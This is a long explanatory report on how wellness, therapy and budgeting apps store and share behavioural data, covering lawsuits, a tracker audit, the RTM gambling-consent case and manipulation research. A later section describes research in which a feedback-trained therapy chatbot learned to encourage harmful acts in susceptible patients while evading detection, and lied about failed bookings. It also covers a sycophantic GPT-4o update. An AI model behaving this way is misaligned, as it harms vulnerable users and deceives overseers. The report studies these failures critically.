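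No court has ruled on the claims. Levine (2026), in *Hims & Hers Sued Over Sharing Health Data With Meta, Snap*, reported that three private lawsuits were under way alongside the government's lawsuit and that the judge had scheduled a hearing for 7 January 2027. The evidence is unusually specific for this stage because the dispute is partly over file names and upload totals that both companies can check.

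### Flo and Opal

Companies usually settle these cases, so courts have rarely had to decide whether the sharing was unlawful. One exception is a case about Flo, an app in which women record their periods, sex lives and pregnancies. Users sued Flo and the companies that received data from it. In August 2025 a federal jury in San Francisco found that Meta had broken California's Invasion of Privacy Act by collecting, without users' consent, what they entered in Flo. Meta disputed the verdict and said that its terms forbid developers from sending it health information.

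The other defendants, including Google and Flo itself, settled without admitting wrongdoing. Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal* reports that the judge said he would give the $59.5 million settlement final approval, after taking 5% off the lawyers' request for $19 million in fees. The verdict matters beyond the money because the jury held the recipient of the data responsible, when most of the risk had previously fallen on the apps that sent it.

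A November 2026 case involving Opal is closer to the behavioural models in wellness apps. Opal blocks distracting apps and websites, including gambling and day-trading ones, for people who want to use their phones less. New users answer questions about their habits, goals, and triggers, so some describe a trigger pattern on their first day.

Christian Mosquera, who says he used Opal for about a year, claims that the company sent Amplitude, an analytics firm, users' onboarding answers along with account IDs and records of focus sessions. Richards (2026) reports in *Opal app class action* that Opal tells users in its privacy policy that their private data stays on their device, and promises never to disclose personal data to unrelated third parties "under any circumstances, ever".

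Mosquera also says that Amplitude's tools can copy groups of users to Facebook, Google and TikTok for advertising, but it would take evidence from inside Opal to show that the company used them this way. Richards includes no reply from Opal, and no court has ruled on the claims.

### Trackers in 25 therapy and coaching apps

Lawsuits cover only companies that someone chose to sue. *What's On Your Mind?* (Georgiou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 popular Android apps for therapy, journaling, meditation and life coaching, including Headspace, Replika and Wysa, and compared its findings with each app's privacy policy.

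The researchers began with static tests, which examine an app's files without running it. Their software searched each app for code from 432 known trackers. They then ran 20 of the 25 apps on a Samsung phone in July and August 2026 and recorded which companies' servers each one contacted. The other five needed an access code from an employer or healthcare provider. The researchers could decrypt and read the traffic of eight apps. For the other 12, they could see only where the data was going.

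All 25 apps contained at least one tracker, and 24 contained at least one that the developer had not named in the privacy policy. The exception was Limbic, whose developer named both of its trackers but did not disclose that the app could ask for microphone access. In total, the developers named 19 of the 127 trackers.

| App | Trackers found in the app | Named in the privacy policy |
|---|---|---|
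| Talkie | 21 | 0 |
| Aura | 11 | 1 |
| Happify | 11 | 2 |
| Replika | 6 | 0 |
| MindDoc | 5 | 4 |
| Limbic | 2 | 2 |
| All 25 apps | 127 | 19 |

The figure of 24 out of 25 includes every kind of tracker, so it sounds worse than it is. The two most common were Google's Firebase, which provides analytics and other services to developers, and Crashlytics, which reports crashes. Many users would not mind a crash report that contained nothing personal. The network test is a better measure of the advertising route. In that test, 14 of the 20 apps contacted at least one company that sells adverts or measures which advert led someone to install an app. Talkie, an AI companion app, contacted eight advertising networks, none of which its developer had disclosed.

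Georgiou and colleagues are concerned that a tracker can reveal a lot about someone without receiving their diagnosis. Android gives each phone an advertising ID, which is the same in every app on the phone unless the user resets or deletes it. If Denise has a therapy app and a shopping app that both send this ID to Facebook, Facebook can connect the two and infer from her use of the therapy app that she is looking for help with her mental health. Nine of the 25 apps contained Facebook's code, and six of their developers had not mentioned Facebook in their privacy policies. Georgiou and colleagues could not see which identifiers each tracker received, so they did not observe any app sending a diagnosis to an advertiser.

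The researchers also worry that such data could reach data brokers, companies that buy and sell personal information. They cite a 2023 investigation in which 11 brokers offered to sell data about Americans' mental health, in some cases for as little as six cents a record in bulk. The researchers did not trace any data from the 25 apps to a broker.

Four of the apps (Wysa, Youper, Happify and Aura) showed new users a promise that their information was private or confidential, but all four contained undisclosed trackers. According to the study, this does not prove deliberate misconduct, since developers often add other companies' code without checking it closely.

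The first replies from developers support that explanation, although users' data goes to the same places whether or not the developer knows. After the researchers contacted all 25 developers in November 2026, Limbic said that the microphone permission had come with a customer support tool and that it would remove the permission. Noah said that its app did not use the camera permission it declared. Hapday agreed that it should have named its outside services, and it updated its policy on 18 November. No other developer replied within four days.

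### AI providers and human reviewers

To see where chat text goes, the researchers typed a made-up phrase, PURPLE-CANARY-1234, into the apps' chats. In the five apps where they could both use the chat and decrypt the traffic, the phrase went to the app's own servers. They could not trace it beyond those servers. A developer can forward a journal entry from its servers to an AI company without leaving any sign on the user's phone.

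Users therefore have to rely on the privacy policy. The developers of 14 of the 25 apps disclose that outside AI providers process user data, but only five say which ones. Rosebud, a journaling app, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Groq. The other nine use general terms such as "AI services", so users don't know which company to ask about their data. Talkie, Ash and Neurofit are built around AI chatbots, but their developers don't mention outside AI processing and may run the models themselves, which an outsider cannot check.

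Even a privacy policy that names recipients can leave some out. Georgiou and colleagues found that the Rosebud app downloads a list of the models it uses. The list included one from Google, which is missing from the policy. They found a more direct leak in Rocky, a coaching app that sends the text of each coaching message to Amazon's speech service to turn it into audio. Rocky's policy mentions neither Amazon nor speech synthesis. These messages come from the coach, but a reply about a user's drinking still reveals the subject.

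The provider may also keep the text for its own purposes. The developers of Noah, Pi, 7 Cups and Youper say they use what people write to train AI models, while those of Stoic and Wysa rule it out. Seven others mention AI in their policies but say nothing about training.

The recipients include AI company staff and contractors who read some conversations to check for abuse, investigate complaints or improve the model. OpenAI said in August 2025 that when its systems detect a user planning to harm someone else, they send the conversation to a small team of reviewers, who can ban the account and may refer an imminent threat to the police. It said it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

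Human review of ChatGPT conversations became the subject of a lawsuit in September 2026. Reviewers can catch dangerous cases that software would misjudge. But a user who would let a computer process an account of a very distressing experience may feel differently about a stranger reading it. The chat window looks the same whether or not a person reads the conversation.

### Budgeting apps and data aggregators

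Finance apps have had less scrutiny of this kind. In early 2022, Maldita.es, Tactical Tech and SocialTIC, three organisations that work on digital rights and misinformation, investigated Fintonic, You Need a Budget (YNAB), Splitwise, Tricount and Revolut. Fifteen users authorised the organisations to request copies of their data under European data protection law, and SocialTIC's technicians examined the trackers in some of the apps.

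The copies contained the notes people wrote next to their expenses, including entries for cocaine, marijuana and a contraceptive pill. From one Tricount user's records, the investigators could reconstruct an entire trip, including a payment for a public toilet and the names of the people who went along. One company sent the investigators the wrong person's file, which contained an email address, IP address and location from an account closed in 2019. The company said this was a one-off error in handling the request by hand and that it had told the person affected.

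The investigators found third-party trackers in all five apps. Fintonic said in its main data policy that it transferred no personal data to third parties, but its app included marketing tools such as AppsFlyer and Leanplum. YNAB's app used mParticle, a marketing service that can link an account to what its owner did in the app before signing up. When the investigators asked YNAB who received a user's data, it listed categories such as "marketing services" and "financial aggregation services" but named no companies.

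The investigators could see which trackers were in the apps and what the companies had stored, but not what data had passed between them, so their findings do not show that a tracker received the note about cocaine. Meta told them that it forbids other companies to send it financial data such as account numbers, income and bank balances. The investigators pointed out that this list did not include spending habits.

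The data aggregator, by contrast, receives the transactions themselves. YNAB used MX and Plaid, and Plaid now also serves ChatGPT and Claude. According to the privacy policy that the investigators quote, Plaid could collect a person's name, address, birth date, account number, balances, loans and list of transactions, and sometimes information about their employer. It could also use the data "to derive inferences", such as the person's location and annual income. An aggregator can thus add its own inferences about users, who may think of it as only a login screen.

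MX described a more commercial use, processing aggregate data about its clients' customers to help the clients promote loans, credit cards and mortgages. Aggregate data describes groups, so this is not the same as selling an individual's bank history. But records people share to control their spending can still help lenders decide which products to promote to them.

These policies date from 2022, and both companies may have changed them since. Someone who links a bank account still has to understand the practices of the app, the aggregator and every company either of them uses. If Denise connected her checking account to a budgeting app, she would see one company's name on the screen, but at least two companies could see which sellers she bought from late at night.

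## Does tapping "accept" count as consent when the user is vulnerable?

Companies often justify their use of personal data by pointing out that the user tapped "accept". UK and EU data protection law sets conditions for that tap to count as consent. These conditions are hardest to apply to vulnerable users, meaning people who are easier to harm or exploit because of circumstances such as addiction, depression, debt or youth.

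A former gambling addict, whom the courts call RTM to protect his identity, tested the conditions for valid consent by suing the online betting company Sky Betting and Gaming. He won in January 2025 and lost on appeal in April 2026, and the case has now reached the UK Supreme Court. The case is relevant to wellness apps because Sky Betting kept a behavioural model of each customer, and the lawsuit forced the company to disclose what the model contained.

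### What the law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK kept in its own version after leaving the EU, defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, made through a statement or clear action. The company must prove all of this on the balance of probabilities, and the person can withdraw consent at any time. The Court of Appeal's *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026), which involved one of the companies behind Sky Betting, reviews earlier cases on each condition.

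| Condition | What it requires | A practice that judges rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Freely given | The person has a real choice and can refuse without losing out | A phone company made customers fill in an extra form to refuse storage of their identity documents |
| Specific | The person agrees to this particular use, separately from anything else | A political group sent insurance adverts to people who had signed up for its Brexit newsletter |
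| Informed | The company explains the use clearly and in enough detail | An online lottery did not explain properly how its cookies worked |
| Unambiguous | The person does something active to agree | The same lottery ticked the consent box in advance and left players to untick it |

The GDPR's explanatory notes say that consent is unlikely to be free where there is a "clear imbalance" between the two sides, as there often is between a citizen and a public authority. They also presume that consent is not free if a company provides its service only to people who agree to a use of their data that the service does not need.

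Consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data. A company can instead rely on its "legitimate interests" if the use is necessary for them. But separate British rules require consent for most marketing emails and for cookies, which are small files that a website stores on someone's device. A betting company can therefore argue that it may profile its customers without asking them, but it generally needs their consent to email them offers based on those profiles.

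### What Sky Betting recorded about RTM

RTM used his legal right to request copies of his data, and the lawsuit then produced far more. The Guardian's *UK betting giants under fire for ads targeting at-risk gamblers* (2025) reports that the material filled more than 2,400 spreadsheets. He had lost £46,000 in all, over ten years of gambling according to Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling*, but his claim covered only two years.

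Computer Weekly's *High Court* describes evidence that Sky Betting held about 500 data points on each customer at any one time and updated them continually. Some were computed, such as the customer's favourite time of day to gamble. The marketing team used the data to group customers and build propensity models. Decision Marketing describes one that predicted whether someone who bet before matches would also bet during them, and another that predicted whether a bingo player would try side games. A third flagged customers with "abnormally high activity" on a product so that the company could improve its offers to them. This account comes largely from AWO, the law firm that represented RTM, but Sky Betting had to disclose the models.

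Unusually heavy gambling can be a sign of addiction. Sky Betting's witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive "high-value" customers might also be among those most at risk of harm. The company's safeguard was to stop marketing to customers it rated as high-risk, but its models never rated RTM that way and instead rated him "high value". In a finding quoted by Bailiwick Express, the High Court judge said that RTM's means were too modest for him to reach the financial triggers, even when he was spending all the money he could get.

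RTM received at least 1,389 marketing emails in 2017 and 2018, starting in late July 2017, an average of more than two a day. In August 2018 alone, Sky Betting selected him for 114 email campaigns. His responses went back into the data and helped shape later offers. Sky Betting suspended his account on safer-gambling grounds in late 2018 or early 2019, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1428*. The company says it has since made significant changes to its controls.

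Refusing cookies would not have stopped these emails. The Court of Appeal accepted Sky Betting's evidence that it built its customer profiles mainly from transactions and used cookie data for other purposes, such as social media adverts. A budgeting app can likewise build a behavioural model from payment data it already holds, without a tracker.

### Why RTM won in the High Court

Sky Betting could point to several occasions on which RTM had agreed. In April 2017 he closed a cookie banner whose only button was "accept and close". Three months later, according to the company's records, he turned marketing on, though he did not remember doing so. In April 2018, shortly before the GDPR took effect, Sky Betting asked its customers to consent again. According to its records, RTM ticked four boxes to confirm that he had read and accepted the new terms and privacy notice, then chose to "continue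 with my current preferences". He said that he had not read the notice, and that if he ticked anything it was to make the material go away.

Mrs Justice Collins Rice ruled for him on 23 January 2025. She divided consent into three strands:

- **Subjective consent** is what the person actually thought, understood and wanted.
- **Autonomous choice** is whether the person decided freely how much attention to give the matter. Someone who skips a clear privacy notice because it is boring has made a free choice, and the law can hold them to it.
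- **Evidence** is what the company can show, such as a box that the person had to tick, to make a free choice probable.

In her view, the law sets a fairly low standard for subjective consent but a high one for autonomous choice. She reasoned that people are entitled to decide how carefully to consent, and that businesses cannot look into every customer's state of mind.

RTM had clicked on the cookie banner without thinking, and he had little idea that his betting shaped the marketing he received. That alone would not have won him the case, because he might have freely chosen not to read the banner. But the judge accepted his evidence that his addiction had impaired all his decisions about gambling. He had ticked the boxes to get to the next bet. She therefore held that he had not given his consent freely enough, though she acknowledged that this might be "a fine balance".

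The judge thought the 2018 process good enough to show that most customers had made a free choice. It still failed for RTM, because a company must be able to prove the consent of the particular person who challenges it. She recognised that even the best system would sometimes collect invalid consent from an addict, so betting companies could never remove this risk. She thought it fair for them to bear it, since they market to existing customers for commercial reasons and not because gambling requires it.

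### Why he lost on appeal

The Court of Appeal unanimously overturned the ruling on 21 April 2026. Lord Justice Warby, who wrote the judgment, held that consent is an outward act. The law defines it as an "indication", and whether that indication is specific, informed, unambiguous and freely given depends on the dealings between the company and the user and on the general nature of their relationship. The company does not have to prove what was in the user's mind, and that particular user's vulnerability makes no difference.

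His main practical argument was that no company could comply with the High Court's test, because it could not know which customers had a hidden addiction. Shops that sell alcohol would face the same problem, as would any business whose customer clicked "accept" because a blackmailer had told them to. He also found the test too vague, because the judge had assessed the quality of RTM's consent without a defined measure or a clear threshold. The law generally holds adults with mental capacity to their unwise decisions, and the judge had accepted that RTM had capacity.

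The two judges drew opposite conclusions from Collins Rice's finding that RTM wanted the marketing and perhaps even craved it. She held that his agreement did not count because of the craving, while Warby took the craving as a sign that RTM did wish to agree.

Sky Betting also won on procedural grounds. RTM had argued mainly that he never opted in and that the company's consent process was inadequate. He had not argued that addiction made his consent invalid, so Sky Betting had no proper chance to answer the point on which it had lost.

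Both Sky Betting and the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, had proposed a compromise in which consent might be invalid if the company knew, or ought to have known, that a customer was addicted. RTM's lawyers did not adopt this argument, and the court rejected it. Warby thought it would bring back questions about the customer's state of mind and add new ones about what the company knew. The company might have to prove a negative, such as that it had no reason to suspect an addiction. He also pointed out that the GDPR requires companies to make reasonable efforts to check for a parent's consent when the user is a child, which implies that they have no such duty towards other groups.

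The case must now go back to the High Court, where RTM can still argue that Sky Betting used his data unfairly and broke other data protection principles. He is also trying to restore his victory on consent. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026), the justices gave him permission to appeal "in part" on 28 September 2026. The court's summary lists three issues. One is whether consent has any subjective element, and the other two concern how the Court of Appeal handled the case. The summary does not specify which issues the justices agreed to hear, so it is unclear whether they will consider the definition of consent.

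### Legal certainty and the people least able to refuse

Lawyers who advise businesses welcomed the April ruling. *Court of Appeal clears the water for gambling marketers* (Lopez, 2026) called it the first appeal ruling on what consent means in UK data protection law. Lopez is a partner at Wiggin, the firm that acted for Sky Betting. *“Consent” must be assessed objectively, says Court of Appeal*, a post on the blog Information Rights and Wrongs (2026), predicted that businesses would welcome the greater certainty after facing claims they might have had no reasonable way to defend.

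Certainty also has some value for users. If a company could lose a case because of a customer's hidden state of mind, it would have a reason to investigate every customer's state of mind, which would lead to larger and more intimate behavioural models. A mental health app might also turn away people with a diagnosis, the people it exists to help, for fear that their consent would be ruled invalid.

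Badly designed consent still fails the objective test. Sky Betting accepted that the way it obtained consent to cookies before the 2018 changes was inadequate. In a separate matter, the Information Commissioner reprimanded the company in September 2024 for using advertising cookies without consent for about seven weeks in early 2023, but found no evidence that the company had deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers.

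However, under this test a clear notice and an unticked box protect the company equally well whether the person ticking it is calm or desperate. Collins Rice expected invalid consent to be rare across all customers, but it would not be spread evenly. If the "high-value" customers include many of those most at risk, the people least able to refuse will be concentrated in the group that marketing targets most.

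Warby's argument about certainty is also weaker against the compromise than against the High Court's test. Under the compromise, Sky Betting would have been responsible only for what it knew or should have known, and it was already rating its customers for risk. It had accepted that a company in its position could operate under such a rule. His objections about complexity and proof still apply, but companies often have to show in court what they knew.

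### A possible route through fairness

Warby suggested that data protection law could protect vulnerable people in other ways. If a user tells a company about a condition that casts real doubt on their ability to choose freely, their tap on "accept" might not count as "unambiguous" consent. Even with valid consent, a company must use data fairly. It might be unfair to keep using someone's data when the company knew, or should have known, that their ability to choose was compromised. A court could then also consider whether the company had broken the Gambling Commission's code for protecting vulnerable people.

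These remarks do not bind later courts, because RTM had not argued his case that way. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) still warned organisations that the remarks may allow a different line of argument. Sky Betting had also conceded at trial that a gambling company cannot rely on its legitimate interests to market to a problem gambler if it has "grounds to know" of the problem. A company's knowledge could therefore still determine whether the marketing was lawful, even though it has no bearing on consent.

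A detailed behavioural model could therefore count against the company that keeps it. A company that has stored "impulsive when low" as an inferred trait would struggle to argue that it didn't know the user was vulnerable. But automated flags are often wrong, so a court would have to decide whether a risk score amounts to knowledge and, if so, how high the score must be.

Courts have recently been cautious about holding companies negligent for harm to vulnerable customers. Clifford Chance (2025), in a briefing on a claim against the betting company Betfair, explained that operators owe gamblers no general duty of care but must step in when they know, or ought to know, of problem gambling. In November 2026 the High Court dismissed a claim against Betfair's operator by the family of Luke Ashton, a customer who had died by suicide. *High Court Dismisses Ashton Negligence Claim Against Betfair*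 (Tupikova, 2026) reported that the court refused to turn the regulator's code into a duty of care. According to *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators* (Evans, 2026), the decision also narrows the circumstances in which an operator can be held to have known about a customer's disorder. Negligence and data protection are different areas of law, so neither ruling settles what counts as fair use of data, but a judge deciding what a company "should have known" may well consider both.

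### What users know about the record

The law requires the company to give people enough information to understand what they are agreeing to, but it doesn't require that they actually understand it. Sky Betting argued that RTM must have noticed how closely its marketing was tailored to him, but the judge believed him when he said that he was "genuinely astounded" by the scale of the profiling, and even by its existence.

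He is only one user, and he had an interest in the outcome. But people who use wellness apps and chatbots have similar reasons to misjudge what is stored about them. ChatGPT saved, unprompted, nearly all of the memories that researchers examined, so users made no decision that might have helped them remember the entries. Users could also easily mistake the highlights on its newer memory page for the whole record.

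Reading the privacy policy may not help either, because nearly all the audited therapy and coaching apps contained trackers their developers had not named. Any consent a developer relied on for such a tracker would probably fail even the objective test, because the developer never gave the user that information.

### Conclusions that come after consent

Even a complete and honest privacy notice can't tell a user exactly what the software will find out about her, because the company writes it before the software has any of her data. Suppose that Denise, the fictional receptionist, lives in Britain, and that on the day she installs her app she agrees to let it use her moods and payments to "give you personal insights". Twelve weeks later the software finds that she shops online after logging a low mood late at night, a pattern nobody knew about when she agreed.

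The company could still have described the kind of conclusion it might draw. In the lottery case, the European court required that people be able to understand how the cookies work. By analogy, Denise would learn much more from "we may work out when you are most likely to overspend" than from "personal insights".

Vague wording also covers less than companies might hope. Subscribers to the Brexit newsletter had agreed to receive information that the group "felt might interest them", and a tribunal held that this did not cover insurance adverts. By the same reasoning, the company would probably need fresh consent to pass Denise's trigger pattern to a retailer, because that would be a secondary use, meaning one for a different purpose than she gave the data for. It probably would not need fresh consent to show the pattern to Denise herself. It is less clear whether her agreement would let the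 company keep "impulsive when low" on file for years, or use it to time offers for its own paid plan.

Companies could ask for consent again whenever the record changes in an important way. Sky Betting asked again in 2018, but RTM's evidence suggests that this can achieve little when the person just wants the boxes to go away. A short notice at the moment of saving, like the one Anthropic shows when Claude stores a sensitive note, at least concerns something specific. But Denise would see it late on a bad night, when she is least likely to think about it.

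Under the Court of Appeal's test, her low mood would not invalidate her consent. The result might be different if the company had used her record to choose that moment to ask. The timing would then be part of how the company dealt with her, which the objective test takes into account. European guidance also rules out consent obtained by pressure. RTM's case did not raise this question.

The company might also decide not to ask for consent. Sky Betting argued that its legitimate interests gave it another legal ground for profiling customers, and a budgeting app could make the same argument about the conclusions it draws from payments. The argument is harder to make if those conclusions reveal something about health, because the GDPR protects health data more strictly, as "special category" data. RTM argued that his betting records belonged in this category because they revealed his addiction,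 but the Court of Appeal did not need to decide the point.

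## Can a behavioural model be used to manipulate the person it describes?

Even when someone has consented to a company using their data, the company, or software it runs, could use that data against them.

### Manipulation and tailored help

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) defines manipulation as influence that "exploits vulnerabilities or conceals its purpose" and so undermines a person's ability to choose for themselves. Persuasion alone is not manipulation, because people can benefit from changing their minds for good reasons.

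The link between Denise's low moods and her late-night shopping can be used to help her or to manipulate her. If her app offers to lock her card until morning and explains why, it helps her with something she wanted when she linked her account. A retailer that times a discount to a bad night exploits a weakness, and she sees only an ordinary advert. The app's own paid plan is a harder case, because it promises to cut late-night spending and might help her, but the company would be selling it at the hour when she finds it hardest to say no.

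One test is whether the company could tell Denise why she is getting the message now and still expect it to work. The card lock passes easily, and the discount probably doesn't. But a message can pass this test and still exploit someone. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* describes a study in which people saw political adverts matched to their personality, some of them after a pop-up warning that the advert might be targeted. The matched adverts kept a persuasive advantage despite the warning.

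A company can deliberately exploit a weakness, for example by listing customers who spend more when they are unhappy and approving a campaign aimed at them. Software can also learn to exploit users without anyone intending it. Developers often train language models by rewarding replies that users like or that keep them talking, and if exploiting some users earns more reward, training can teach the model to do it. The user may suffer the same harm either way, but a deliberate campaign leaves evidence such as emails and audience names, like those in the case against Hims & Hers, while a learned behaviour may show up only in how the model treats certain people.

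Direct evidence that stored emotional data causes harm would show a company or its software using a real person's recorded moods or triggers and leaving that person worse off. The nearest example is RTM, a gambler to whom Sky Betting kept sending offers while its models rated him "high value", but his case was decided on consent, not on how much of his loss the marketing had caused. Researchers have mostly tested the separate steps that could lead to such harm, and there is direct evidence for several of them. It is still an inference that these steps together cause harm in a real wellness or finance app.

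### A chatbot that learned whom to exploit

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest demonstration of learned exploitation. The researchers had a small version of Meta's Llama 3, which already had safety training, act as a therapy chatbot. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generated 76,800 patients with 12 kinds of problem, including drinking, gambling and overspending. The chatbot received each patient's message along with background notes headed "AI Memory", which covered the patient's job, history, thought patterns and character. A chatbot with persistent memory receives its stored notes in much the same way.

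The training ran in rounds:

1. The chatbot replied to a batch of patients.
2. A second language model, playing each patient, rated the reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down.
4. They trained the chatbot to write more replies like the first group and fewer like the second, then started again with the new version.

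The researchers began with invented patients who all rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, whatever they wanted to do. Within a few rounds the chatbot was encouraging violence, theft and drug use. One patient, a pharmacist with a scratch card habit, asked whether she could take medication from work and sell it to buy more cards. The trained chatbot called this "a temporary loan" and told her to keep an eye on the inventory so that nobody would notice.

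Not all real patients would reward such advice, so the researchers then made only some of the simulated patients susceptible, meaning that they gave high ratings to replies that supported their harmful plans. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those patients and give appropriate advice to everyone else.

The chatbot earns the highest reward by identifying the 2% of patients who give the highest ratings when encouraged, and encouraging only them. Encouraging everyone would lose ratings from the other 98%, and encouraging no one would miss the highest ratings from the 2%.

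This makes the behaviour hard to find. A reviewer who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations would see one susceptible patient on average and have about a 36% chance of seeing none. After training with 2% susceptible patients, the chatbot also scored about the same as before on standard benchmarks of toxicity and sycophancy, which is the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy.

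### How the chatbot recognised susceptible patients

In the main experiment's notes, Claude had described the susceptible patients as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Williams and colleagues worried that these strong hints made the task too easy, so they ran follow-up tests that marked the difference in other ways. Half of the patients in these tests were susceptible.

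| What set susceptible patients apart | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|
| No notes, but fairly clear signs in the patient's message | It learned to target them faster than it had with the notes |
| No notes, and only faint signs in the message | It struggled after one exchange but had no trouble after two |
| Nothing at the start, only their replies during the chat | It behaved harmfully in 75% of chats with susceptible patients and 20% of chats with the others |
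| Notes showing that they liked red, while the others liked blue | It learned to target them faster than it had with notes about gullibility |

The colour result matters most for behavioural models. Even if an app deleted every inferred trait that sounds psychological, a model could still work out whom to target from any remaining detail that correlates with susceptibility. In a real record, that might be the time of day someone usually writes.

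The other results show that a chatbot can also find susceptible people without a stored record, from how they write. A lasting record helps it find them sooner and more easily. Without notes, the chatbot needed a second exchange to pick out the less obvious patients, but with good notes it could identify them before they had said anything.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harm in therapy chats. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training often helped, but it backfired in a separate test in which the chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that always failed. The chatbot trained without the filter learned to lie that the booking had gone through, while the one trained with it learned to talk users out of booking, which was harder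 for the filter to catch.

### What the simulation cannot show

Because the patients were language models following instructions, the experiment shows that training can produce targeted harm if some users reward it, but not how many real users would. The researchers chose the 2% figure. They tested smaller shares only to see whether the effect faded, and found little sign that it did. They did not use real people because that would have been expensive and could have hurt the participants.

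The chatbot also had an unusually simple goal. Companies with real chatbots combine user ratings with other signals, such as whether an answer is correct or safe, which may limit the harmful behaviour. But they also have much more data about each user than a page of notes. Williams and colleagues got similar results with larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, so the effect does not depend on one weak model, although all the models they used are now old.

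The simulation also measured only what the chatbot wrote in the therapy chats. A real person with a gambling problem might ignore bad advice, or a friend might talk them out of following it.

### Approval ratings and memory in real chatbots

OpenAI had a milder version of this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the language model behind ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users and also ended up "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

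The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. A small group of users who tried the new version before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback.

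The GPT-4o episode is evidence that rewarding user approval can push a real product towards harmful agreement, even when other rewards are present, but not that a chatbot will single out vulnerable people. People noticed within days because GPT-4o became more agreeable in general. A model that changed its behaviour with only a few users could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

OpenAI also said that users' stored memories had made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) later found that giving models a profile of the user made some of them agree more, but not Llama 4 Scout, possibly because Llama is poor at building such profiles. Information about the user did not make GPT-5.1 more sycophantic either, which suggests that developers can prevent the effect.

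*Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that models using a memory system were more sycophantic than models that read the user's earlier chats, across three memory systems and five language models. Much of the increase came from the step that selects what to remember. This is a reason to worry about short notes in particular. A note such as "Denise shops online when she feels low" leaves out doubts that might have led the model to question her.

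The strongest effects come from stored notes chosen to provoke them. *PersistBench* (2026) gave models notes containing clearly false or extreme views, then asked neutral questions on the same subject. The models repeated the user's views without any pressure. Most people's notes are milder, so the test is better evidence of how the problem works than of how common it is.

A model that agrees with a person's recorded beliefs is not always manipulating them, since it need not have a hidden purpose. The agreement still matters because a helpful adviser should question a belief such as that shopping is the only thing that cheers the person up.

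Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used software to classify 1.5 million real conversations with Claude by whether the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over personal decisions. Severe cases of the most common problem, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In about one in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as several life crises at once.

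In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these problems received more thumbs-up ratings than average. This supports a central assumption in the simulation by Williams and colleagues, that some people reward replies that may harm them. But users who had apparently acted on the chatbot's advice or judgement and regretted it gave fewer thumbs-ups than average. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs gave more, perhaps because they did not know the beliefs were false.

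Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, the part of the training process that scores replies, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On difficult invented prompts, it didn't increase harmful replies by much, so it was safer than raw user ratings would suggest, but it didn't reduce them by much either.

The study examined each conversation separately, so it could not show whether a chatbot exploited what it had stored about someone over months. Sharma and colleagues suggest that memory could even help, because a chatbot with a record of a user's values might be less likely to pull them away from those values.

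### The dispute over personality-targeted adverts

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known test of whether companies can sell more by matching adverts to people's personalities. Facebook did not let advertisers choose people by personality, so the researchers used Likes, the pages and topics that users had marked as favourites. In an older database of personality tests, for example, people who liked "Stargate" tended to be introverted, and people who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted. The researchers showed adverts to Facebook users with these Likes.

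In the first experiment, a British beauty retailer advertised to more than three million women. Some adverts were meant for extraverts and others for introverts, and each group saw both kinds. About 15 in every 100,000 women bought something when the advert matched their personality, compared with about 10 when it didn't. Matching made no difference to how often they clicked.

| Experiment | People reached | What the researchers matched | Result |
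|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer | 3,129,993 | Extraversion | 54% higher odds of a purchase |
| Crossword app | 84,176 | Openness to new experiences | 31% higher odds of an install |
| Puzzle game | 534,250 | Wording for a mostly introverted audience | 15% higher odds of an install |

The gains were large in relative terms but tiny for any one person. The retailer paid £7.80 to £8.32 in advertising for each sale from a matched advert, compared with £10.41 to £15.93 for each sale from a mismatched one. A single Like is a weak clue to personality, as bank records are, but the retailer still seemed to profit from using it.

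Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, replied that the experiments could not show that matching caused the extra sales. A proper experiment assigns adverts to people at random, but Facebook's software tries to show each advert to people who are likely to respond. If it happened to send the matched adverts to keener shoppers, matching would look effective even if it had no effect.

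The matched and mismatched groups for the crossword app were not simply halves of the same audience. Among people whose Likes suggested low openness, the matched advert reached 18,210 and the mismatched one reached 8,926. Unequal budgets might explain the difference, as might the software that Eckles and colleagues were worried about. Nearly all of the experiment's effect came from this low-openness audience. Matching made no significant difference among people high in openness.

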